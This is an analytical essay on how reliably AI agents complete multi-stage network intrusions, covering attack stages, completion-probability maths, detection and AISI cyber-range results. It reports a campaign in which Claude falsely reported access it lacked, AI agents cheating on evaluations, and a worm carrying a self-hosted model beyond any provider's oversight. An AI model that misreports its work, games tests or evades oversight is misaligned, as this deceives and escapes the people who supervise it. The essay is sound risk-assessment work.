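# Multi-stage cyberattacks by AI agents: judging their reliability and the risk from small self-hosted models

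## What a multi-stage intrusion is and what an AI agent does in it

An intrusion is an attacker's unauthorised entry into a computer network. Most intrusions that do serious harm are multi-stage, meaning that the attacker gets control of one machine, often an unimportant one, and works from there towards something worth stealing or breaking. Until recently, skilled people had to do most of this work by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review published in February 2026, found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers use AI in their operations. It did not determine whether attacks have become more frequent or more severe as a result.

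The risk this poses to a network's owner depends largely on how reliable the AI system is and who controls the model. A system that succeeds at most single steps may still seldom finish a long sequence of them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and stop it, but it can't do so when someone has downloaded the model to a private machine.

### The stages of an intrusion

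*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven phases that form a "kill chain", a term from American military doctrine. A failure at any one phase interrupts the whole intrusion. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK, which now lists 15 goals an attacker may have during an intrusion. Five stages are enough for judging an AI system. Suppose the attacker wants the customer database of a mid-sized firm.

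The attacker first gets in through a stolen password, an unpatched internet-facing server, or an email that fools an employee. The attacker then has a foothold, meaning they can run commands on one machine, typically with an ordinary user's rights.

From the foothold, the attacker explores the network to learn which other machines the compromised machine can reach, what runs on them, and who has accounts there. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, lists this as "discovery". To plan the next stage, the attacker needs to work out where the database probably is and which weak points lie on the way to it.

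An ordinary user's rights rarely give access to much, so the attacker tries to gain higher privileges, ideally an administrator's. With these, the attacker can reach data that ordinary users can't, including the stored passwords and keys of other accounts.

With those the attacker can move to other machines, which is called lateral movement. MITRE describes attackers exploring to find their target and then pivoting through several systems and accounts to reach it, so in practice exploring and moving alternate. Each new machine is a new foothold, where the attacker has to map the surroundings and may have to gain more privileges. Lateral movement ends when the attacker is on a machine that can reach the database and has an account there that can read it.

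The attacker then pursues the goal of the intrusion. This may be theft, which means collecting data, packaging it and sending it out of the network, or sabotage, which means altering, interrupting or destroying systems. Both depend on everything gathered earlier. Even with a correct map of the network, the attacker needs the rights to act on it and a working connection to get stolen data out.

AI systems have often failed at these hand-offs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation, and failing to recover from simple errors. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trouble in small models, where a password found early drops out of the model's working memory before it is needed, or the model tries to raise its privileges before it has a foothold. Much of this comes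 from poorly keeping track of the operation rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge, and better tracking may be easier to supply than expertise.

The chain is a simplification. O'Reilly's *The Adversary's Modus Operandi* cautions that the order of tactics shifts with the target and with the attacker's skill and resources, which is why ATT&CK has no fixed order. An attacker whose route is blocked may also find another. The claim by Hutchins and colleagues that a single mitigation breaks the chain therefore holds for one attempt along one route. They expect a determined group to return repeatedly, but hope the defender can use its habits to detect it. An intruder who arrives with a brand-new exploit (a working method of abusing a software flaw) but reuses old tools at the other stages still gives the defender several chances to notice.

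### Agents, harnesses and token budgets

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by running commands, reading the results and choosing the next action until it succeeds or reaches a limit. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) contrasts agents with vulnerability scanners, an older kind of security software. A scanner crawls a website and flags whatever matches its list of known problems, while an agent can choose a part of the site that looks promising, write a test for it and change its approach based on the result.

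A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by supplying tools, memory and instructions. The harness in the experiment by Guan and colleagues has a core that feeds observations back to the model, a memory that stores what the model has found, and a set of tools for dealing with other machines. Guan and colleagues suspect that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked technical facts, which a harness can look up and provide. If so, a test score applies to a model and harness together, and a model that fails with one harness might succeed with another.

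The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one run, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every command and every line of output uses some of it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, therefore plots progress through a simulated 32-step attack against the number of tokens spent. An agent that runs out of tokens at step 16 might have gone further with a larger budget, so a result is hard to interpret if the budget isn't reported.

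### Three degrees of automation

People use "AI attack" for attacks that involve very different amounts of human work. In the least automated, the AI advises a person, who types the commands. In the middle level, the agent carries out whole stages, and a person approves each move to the next stage. In the most automated, the agent runs the whole chain alone, from first access to the goal. A run in which the agent finishes every step without human help is an end-to-end completion.

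Mayoral-Vilches uses a finer scale, modelled on the levels of self-driving cars, that runs from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5 (full autonomy). Advice is his Level 2, and approval by stages covers roughly Levels 3 and 4. Level 5 requires a system to handle every cybersecurity task in all conditions, including repairs, which is more than an attacker needs. An agent could run a whole attack alone on a poorly maintained network and still fall well short of Level 5. So his June 2025 conclusion that no Level 5 system existed never gave much reassurance about attacks, and it is now old.

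He does offer a useful strict rule that anyone who can veto the next action is part of the system. He applies it to XBOW, a commercial product that its makers advertised as fully autonomous when it topped the American leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that pays for reports of software flaws. The company's staff had reviewed the findings before submitting them, so his criticism of the advertising is fair. But they did so to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, which wouldn't apply to a criminal. An assessor should ask whether each human check is necessary for the attack itself or only for a legitimate business.

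In a campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attack did need it. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, describes how a group that Anthropic judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored used the model Claude against about 30 organisations. People set the objectives and rough limits, and the agent did the reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data collection. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, a figure the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats. But the model's output regularly reported access it did not have, and people had to check whether stolen credentials worked, which slowed the campaign. This puts the campaign at the middle degree.

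A case from November 2026 shows how easily one automated stage can be mistaken for a fully automated attack. Google's analysts found a server on which AI agents studied newly released patches, worked out the flaws behind them, and wrote and launched exploits. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), they called it the first time they had seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop". Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* adds that the server also held scripts that could support later stages, such as exploring a victim's network. The scripts are weak evidence that an agent ran those stages unaided, so the case establishes only that no person was needed for first access.

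Commentators who seem to disagree about autonomy are sometimes describing different things, one what agents can do and the other how reliably they do it. In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* stated that agents could already chain the parts of an operation together at computer speed. Four months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that AI systems could not reliably execute long attack sequences and that no end-to-end attack was known in the real world. Both can be right, because agents may be able to chain an attack together but fail on most attempts.

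### The older threat model: tailored or widespread

A threat model describes who might attack which targets, by what means, at what cost, and against which defences. Security teams often base theirs on ATT&CK (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*). In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe the attacker as a criminal group that is technically skilled but less capable than a state, and short of both money and working hours. The group wants as much profit as it can get and does not care who the victims are.

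Such a group, they argue, could go deep or go wide but almost never both. Their simple model of the attacker's accounts explains why:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

In a hypothetical example, a popular program has 10 million users, an obscure one has 10,000, and an attacker can reach 1% of each program's users and make $10 from each person reached. The popular program brings in $1 million and the obscure one $1,000. If an exploit costs $400,000 for the popular program and $4,000 for the obscure one, the attacker earns $600,000 from the popular program but loses $3,000 on the obscure one, even though it is much easier to break. Tailoring attacks to each victim is also unprofitable, because paying a person to spend a day studying each victim's files costs far more than $10. So attackers who use ransomware (malicious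 software that encrypts files and demands payment for their release) treat all their victims alike.

Targeted intrusions reached deep into a network, but the malware in the campaigns that Hutchins and colleagues studied needed an operator with "hands on the keyboard", and skilled operators are scarce. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread widely. In 2017 WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and later that year NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage. But Guan and colleagues point out that each worm carried only the exploits its makers had chosen in advance. A patch for the flaw that both worms used had been available for months before either struck, and that exploit did not work on patched machines.

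An ordinary organisation that patched promptly was fairly safe from worms, and if it held nothing very valuable, a skilled team would probably spend its time elsewhere. Agents make the second protection less reliable because they replace human labour. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. The search cost $1.50 with a conventional scanning tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, but the models found about twice as many passwords, with fewer false alarms. They could also pick out material for blackmail, which previously took a human reader.

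Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that attackers once needed skill, that prewritten tools then gave some ability to people without it, and that AI gives them far more. An anonymous reader commented that the number of unskilled attackers hardly matters, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That is a good argument when the attackers all run the same script, but it is weaker if the tool tries something different on each target.

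### Three kinds of model, and what "covert" means

Discussions of AI attacks often fail to distinguish three kinds of model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can see each request, refuse it and close the account. The most capable commercial models are mostly offered this way. Thieves do steal access to hosted models. Help Net Security reports one case in which a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) used leaked credentials to make millions of requests in about 24 hours. The episode ended with the credentials being revoked, which is possible only when users need an account to reach the model.

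An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Some open-weight models are large, including Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot's licence lets third parties run the model on their own infrastructure. Running a model of that class requires bought or rented server hardware, which costs money and usually leaves billing records.

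Small models fit on one graphics processor (GPU), and the smallest can run on a laptop or an embedded device such as a router. Most are also open-weight, so the terms "small", "open-weight" and "self-hosted" are easily confused. A self-hosted model can be any size, as long as it runs on machines its user controls. Schneier on Security claims that smaller open models, especially in groups, are already "just as good as the frontier models", but cites no measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models were too large to build into malware. Within months, Guan and colleagues contradicted this in a laboratory with a worm that carried a single-GPU model. The embedded devices it infected still sent their queries to machines with a GPU instead of running the model themselves, so a device that an agent can take over cannot necessarily run the agent.

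"Covert" here describes a model that runs where no provider or other overseer can see what it does, though the victim may still detect the attack. The worm that Guan and colleagues built was covert in this sense because it depended on no company that could monitor it or switch it off, but they deliberately gave it no means of covering its tracks on the network. Google's analysts, quoted by Help Net Security, likewise found that the agent tools criminals now use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

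An assessor then has seven questions to work through:

1. Given an agent's chance of getting past each step, how likely is it to finish the whole chain, and how much do repeated attempts help?
2. What do results on simulated networks establish, and under which harness, token budget and defences?
3. Do real intrusions bear the test results out?
4. As agents become more reliable, which attackers and which targets have to enter the threat model?
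5. How small can a model be and still carry out a useful part of an attack?
6. Who can see a given model in use, and who can stop it?
7. Does the next unit of money or political effort do more good in restricting models or in protecting their targets?

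## Calculating the chance that a whole attack succeeds

### The product rule and its inverse

To finish an attack chain, an agent has to get past every step. Suppose its chance of getting past each step is p, whatever happened at the steps before. Its chance of finishing a chain of n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times:

chance of completing the chain = p^n

An attack on one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks takes 32 steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes all 32 in about 3% of runs. With a step success rate of 95% it completes them in 19% of runs, with 98% in 52%, and with 99% in 72%. An evaluator who tested only single steps would see little difference between the agents at 90% and 99%, but the agent at 99% completes the attack about 20 times as often.

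A small improvement in the success rate of each step matters more in a longer chain. Raising that rate from 95% to 96% increases the chance of completing a five-step chain from 77% to 82%, and a 32-step chain from 19% to 27%.

An assessor often has the completion rate and wants the step rate, which means running the rule backwards:

step success rate = (completion rate)^(1/n)

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A completion rate of 30% implies a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and 60% implies about 98.4%. So a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the completion rate.

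Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, though. At 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true completion rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. The corresponding ranges for the step rate are narrow (92% to 98.7%, and 96% to 99.6%), but they widen again when used to predict a longer attack. For a chain of 64 steps, a step rate from 92% to 98.7% gives a completion rate between 0.4% and 43%.

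### Retries and detection

An agent that fails a step can often try again. If the second try is independent of the first, the agent fails the step only when both tries fail, so a 90% chance of success rises to 99% (1 − 0.1 × 0.1). Allowing one such retry at every step raises the chance of completing a 32-step chain from 3% to 72%.

Starting the whole attack again helps far less. Two complete runs at 90% per step give only a 7% chance that at least one succeeds, because restarting loses all progress. Similarly, when McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using a fixed number of tokens in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, splitting the tokens between several fresh attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works in an environment that keeps its state, such as software engineering. They used their cybersecurity data only to plot success against token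 budget, so applying this finding to intrusions is an analogy. Those plots show success in cybersecurity tests rising with the budget, and a larger budget allows more retries, among other things.

An agent can retry a failed step only if it knows the step failed. In the cybersecurity tests that McFadyen and colleagues used, the evaluators told the model whether it had completed the task. An intruder gets no such confirmation, and in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed, Claude regularly reported access it did not have. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step and recognises every failure, one retry per step raises that chance to 99%, and the agent completes 72% of 32-step chains. If it recognises only half of its failures, the chance per step rises only to 94.5%, and it completes 16% of the chains.

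Retries also give defenders more chances to notice the attack. If each action (a command, a login attempt, a connection to another machine) has a 0.1% chance of alerting them, the chance that m actions all go unnoticed is 0.999^m. That is 37% for 1,000 actions and 14% for 2,000.

Suppose one step succeeds on only 1% of tries, and each try takes 20 actions. On an unwatched network, an agent that can make 100 tries has a 63% chance of completing the step. On the watched network, its chance of completing the step before anyone notices is only 31%, and even unlimited tries raise this only to 33%.

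The table applies the same assumptions to the whole 32-step chain, with detection ending the attack.

| Step success rate | One try per step, no detection | Up to two tries per step, no detection | Up to two tries per step, 0.1% detection per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 47% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% | 51% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | 52% |

On the watched network, greater skill soon stops helping. Even an agent that never fails needs 640 actions, and the chance that all of them go unnoticed is only 53%. To do better, it has to act less often or less conspicuously. Halving the number of actions raises the maximum chance of success to 73%. If the defender raises the chance of detection to 1% per action, the maximum for 640 actions drops to 0.2%. The 0.1% chance of detection per action used here is an illustration, not a figure to apply to real networks. The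 example still shows why a completion rate from an undefended test network, where noisy retries carry no risk of detection, can't be used as the rate for a watched network.

The detection formula also assumes independence, which makes it overstate the defender's chance of detecting an attack. A monitoring rule tends to catch a given kind of action every time or never. Suppose half of all networks notice nothing and the other half notice 0.2% of actions, for an average of 0.1%. An agent then gets through 2,000 actions unnoticed on 51% of networks, rather than the 14% that the formula gives for the average rate.

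### The half-life account

The product rule needs a count of steps, and there is no natural way to count them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a version that uses time instead. It reanalyses *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research non-profit METR. METR gives agents software tasks, times skilled people on most of them, and reports each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

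Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard account. Success then decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life:

chance of success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t / 50% time horizon)

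Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord reasoned that a long task may be a string of subtasks that must all succeed, so their chances multiply. He took the rule's fit to the data as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The account predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues reported that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25. If noise were the only cause of the difference, some ratios should have been above 0.32.

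The figures METR published for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 fit the half-life account much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. From the same 50% horizon, the half-life account predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

Some of this gap may be noise. In January METR (2026) gave the 50% horizon on that set of tasks a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. At the bottom of that range, the half-life prediction falls to 35 minutes, not far from 27. In a March research note, METR (2026) suggested that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and could not rule out 50%. Even the larger correction would raise the ratio only to 0.14. One model's figures could not settle the question, but the half-life predictions all err in the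 same direction.

Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted the Weibull, a more flexible curve from survival analysis, to METR's data. If its shape parameter k is 1, the hazard is constant; if k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on; and if k is above 1, it rises. He found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and withdrew the constant-hazard model.

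The two accounts give different results for a long attack. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and the attack would take a skilled person 20 hours, the agent's chance of success is 6% under the half-life account and 20% under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The half-life account is more optimistic when the required reliability is high. Based on Opus 4.5's December horizon, it puts the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes, while the same Weibull curve puts it at about 15 seconds.

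Even the Weibull curve doesn't explain Opus 4.5 well. A k of 0.6 implies that the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, but the ratio for Opus 4.5 is 0.09, which would need a k of about 0.48. Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was close to those for other agents, which Ord found puzzling. Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve and METR's S-shaped curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve.

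It is also doubtful that the hazard really falls within a task. Ord pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard on each task. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hazard seems to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

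Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no success curve of the kind METR or Hamilton fitted, however precise, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes. If it is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task of the same kind succeeds, because the agent has as many chances to fail in each case. If the hazard falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if the hazard rises, it is shorter.

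Zhao applied this to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. In METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. The newer data are less clear. Three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison showed the same pattern, but none of ten models did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

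This is a single-author preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, which he then checked. The result also depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. The "rising hazard" may only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The result is enough to show that we can't confidently claim agents become less likely to fail the longer they survive, but it doesn't re-establish the half-life model.

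An assessor can still reasonably use the half-life to get a rough figure for tasks close to the 50% horizon, but it is a bad way to extrapolate from that horizon to the 98% or 99% step success rates that long chains need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. METR also warns there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the check on Opus 4.5 is hard to repeat on the strongest newer models.

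### Where independence fails

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact share of runs that finish, even if the steps aren't independent, provided each rate is measured on the runs that reached that step. Using one rate for every step, borrowing rates from tests of isolated steps, or treating retries as independent can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on the shortcut.

If an agent passes each of 31 steps 99% of the time and one hard step 30% of the time, it completes the whole attack 22% of the time. Its average step success rate is 96.8%. Applying the product rule to that average gives 36%, which overstates the agent's chance of success. Perfecting the 31 easy steps would raise the completion rate only to 30%.

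Assuming that retries are independent causes a larger error when a step is hard. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. If retries were independent, two tries would solve 75% of tasks and ten would solve nearly all. With this split, however, two tries would solve 58%, and no number of tries would solve more than 67%.

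Other AI systems show the same pattern as GPT-5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined repeated runs by 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. If runs were independent and their success depended only on task length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures, but 83% were. This can happen without one run influencing another if tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for a given system, because an attacker who retries still faces the same obstacle.

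But the same variation makes the product rule underestimate how often long chains succeed. For example, an agent might have a step success rate of 99% on half of all networks and 91% on the rest. Using the average of 95%, the rule predicts that the agent would complete 19% of 32-step attacks. It would actually complete 39%, nearly all of them on the weaker networks. This spread benefits an attacker who doesn't care which networks it breaches. A security lead defending one network learns little from either figure and needs to know which kind of network it is.

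Early errors that spread, by contrast, lower the chance of success. Misreading the network map at step 5 can cause an agent to fail at step 20, and Guan and colleagues saw small models lose a password before they needed it. Tests of isolated steps miss such failures because each test starts with no earlier mistakes. An agent that passes 98% of steps in these tests would be expected to complete 52% of 32-step attacks. If accumulated mistakes lower its success rate to 95% on each of the last 16 steps, it would complete only 32%.

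Agents can also correct their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of an older and a newer model and found that the newer one was much more likely to adapt to its mistakes instead of repeating an action that had failed. Multiplying first-try success rates ignores these corrections and so underestimates the agent's chance of completing the attack.

Recovery also makes it harder to infer an agent's per-step reliability from its completion rate. A completion rate of 60% over 32 steps implies that the agent eventually gets past 98.4% of steps. One agent could do this on first tries alone, while another could succeed on 87% of first tries and always have one independent retry. Both would score the same on an undefended network. If any failed try raised an alarm that ended the attack, the agent that needs no retries would still complete 60% of attacks, but the other would complete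 only about 1%. Evaluators should therefore report how many tries each step took as well as whether the agent got past it.

Finally, a real network usually offers more than one route to the target, so calculating the chance for only one route gives too low a figure. If an agent has a 19% chance along each of two independent routes, it has a 35% chance of succeeding by at least one. Routes usually share some steps, however, and if these two share their first 20 and split only for the last 12, the chance is 28%. A defender gains most from closing a shared step, because that blocks both routes, while closing a step after the split still leaves the attacker a 19% chance by the other route.

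## Reading the results of tests on simulated networks

The success rates used in such calculations come from tests, and many of the public ones come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2026 AISI reported that a model had finished one of its simulated company networks for the first time. By December two models had finished a much harder network in every completed run. How much this should worry a particular organisation depends on what the networks contained and how much ten or twelve runs can show.

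### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

AISI tests agents on narrow tasks and on cyber ranges. A narrow task checks one skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, in a small self-contained set-up. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the agent has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time.

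A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to carry out a long attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts build its ranges and arrange the weaknesses in a sequence. "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack used in the earlier calculations, spans about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network). The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues write that this involves stolen credentials, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Its other early range, "Cooling Tower", concerns operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery.

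On both ranges the agent starts with access to the network, so AISI's "end-to-end attack" does not include the break-in. To estimate the chance of a whole intrusion succeeding, an assessor has to multiply the completion rate by the chance of getting in.

Ranges test whether an agent can combine skills as well as whether it has them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a benchmark of long attack scenarios, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail to combine them into an operation. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk, but its observation suggests that they overestimate it, because a model that can do the separate tasks may still be unable to carry out the whole attack.

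The 32 steps of The Last Ones serve as checkpoints, which AISI groups into nine milestones. They distinguish an agent that gets stuck on the first machine from one that reaches the database but can't get the data out, when a record of only success or failure would count both as failures. However, the average number of steps completed is easily mistaken for a success rate. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%) but finished only 3 of its 10 runs. An agent that finishes half its runs and fails immediately in the others averages 16 steps, and so does an agent that gets stuck after step 16 every time and never steals anything.

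The average helps show where an agent fails. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps. If the model were equally likely to get past every step, a 30% completion rate would imply that unfinished runs stop after about 12 steps on average. The harder steps therefore probably come late in the attack, although seven runs are too few to be sure.

AISI repeats each test because a language model's choices are partly random, so the same agent may take a different path through the network each time. The runs also have to start from the same conditions, because later runs are easier if the evaluator doesn't restore the network after each one. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, describes a model that used the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money.

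An agent can also reach a checkpoint without the skill the evaluators meant to measure. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of successful runs as well as count the runs.

### The cyber time horizon and its ceiling

AISI also calculates a time horizon for its narrow tasks, as METR does for software tasks, but at a success rate of 80%. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI says this figure applies only to tasks that resemble those in its suite, and only when the agent uses no more than 2.5 million tokens on each.

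In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow within a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when AISI left out each model in turn, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one model. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

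Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, then did so well that the suite could no longer measure them. The longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token cap. An evaluator needs tasks that the agent fails at least a fifth of the time to locate an 80% horizon. Without them, the evaluator can't tell whether the horizon is 15 hours or 150.

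Six tasks are also a small sample of the long tasks an attacker might set. An agent that can reliably solve all six might still be able to solve only 54% of tasks of that length. So the results rule out a short horizon for these two models, but they aren't enough to estimate precisely how long the horizon is.

An agent may be able to do more than its score under a token cap suggests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its cap at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. It states that the cap understates what the models can do, and that without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. Recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so a low fixed cap probably also understates the speed of progress. AISI later reported that raising the caps changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

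An attacker would have little reason to keep to this cap. AISI puts the cost of a range test with 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2. AISI gives agents up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

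### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Before April 2026, no model had finished The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model after Mythos Preview, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the parts of that network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

The Mythos Preview that finished 6 of 10 runs in May was a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), and it also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. An assessor who looks up a result by model name alone may therefore find an outdated one. By July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones, so the test could no longer separate the strongest models well.

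The next harder simulation AISI published was Zero Energy, which models the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its design. The network has separate sets of accounts and permissions for its corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work. The network also signs or encrypts its internal traffic and runs endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on each machine).

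The agent started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to gain control of the research systems by obtaining the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password.

Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy also has no planted route to the goal. When evaluators plant a route, they know that the agent can succeed, and they are testing whether it finds the weaknesses they left. Nobody had established in advance that success was possible on Zero Energy. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC's review had found no complete route.

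OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although it had nearly completed The Last Ones.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
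| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

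GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solve. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The cost per success includes the money spent on failed runs, so it is close to the cost of one successful run only when the agent almost never fails. An agent that spends $100 per run and finishes one run in four costs $400 per success. On Zero Energy the two costs are nearly the same, which makes the low cost of a successful run more striking than it would be for an agent that finished 3 runs in 10.

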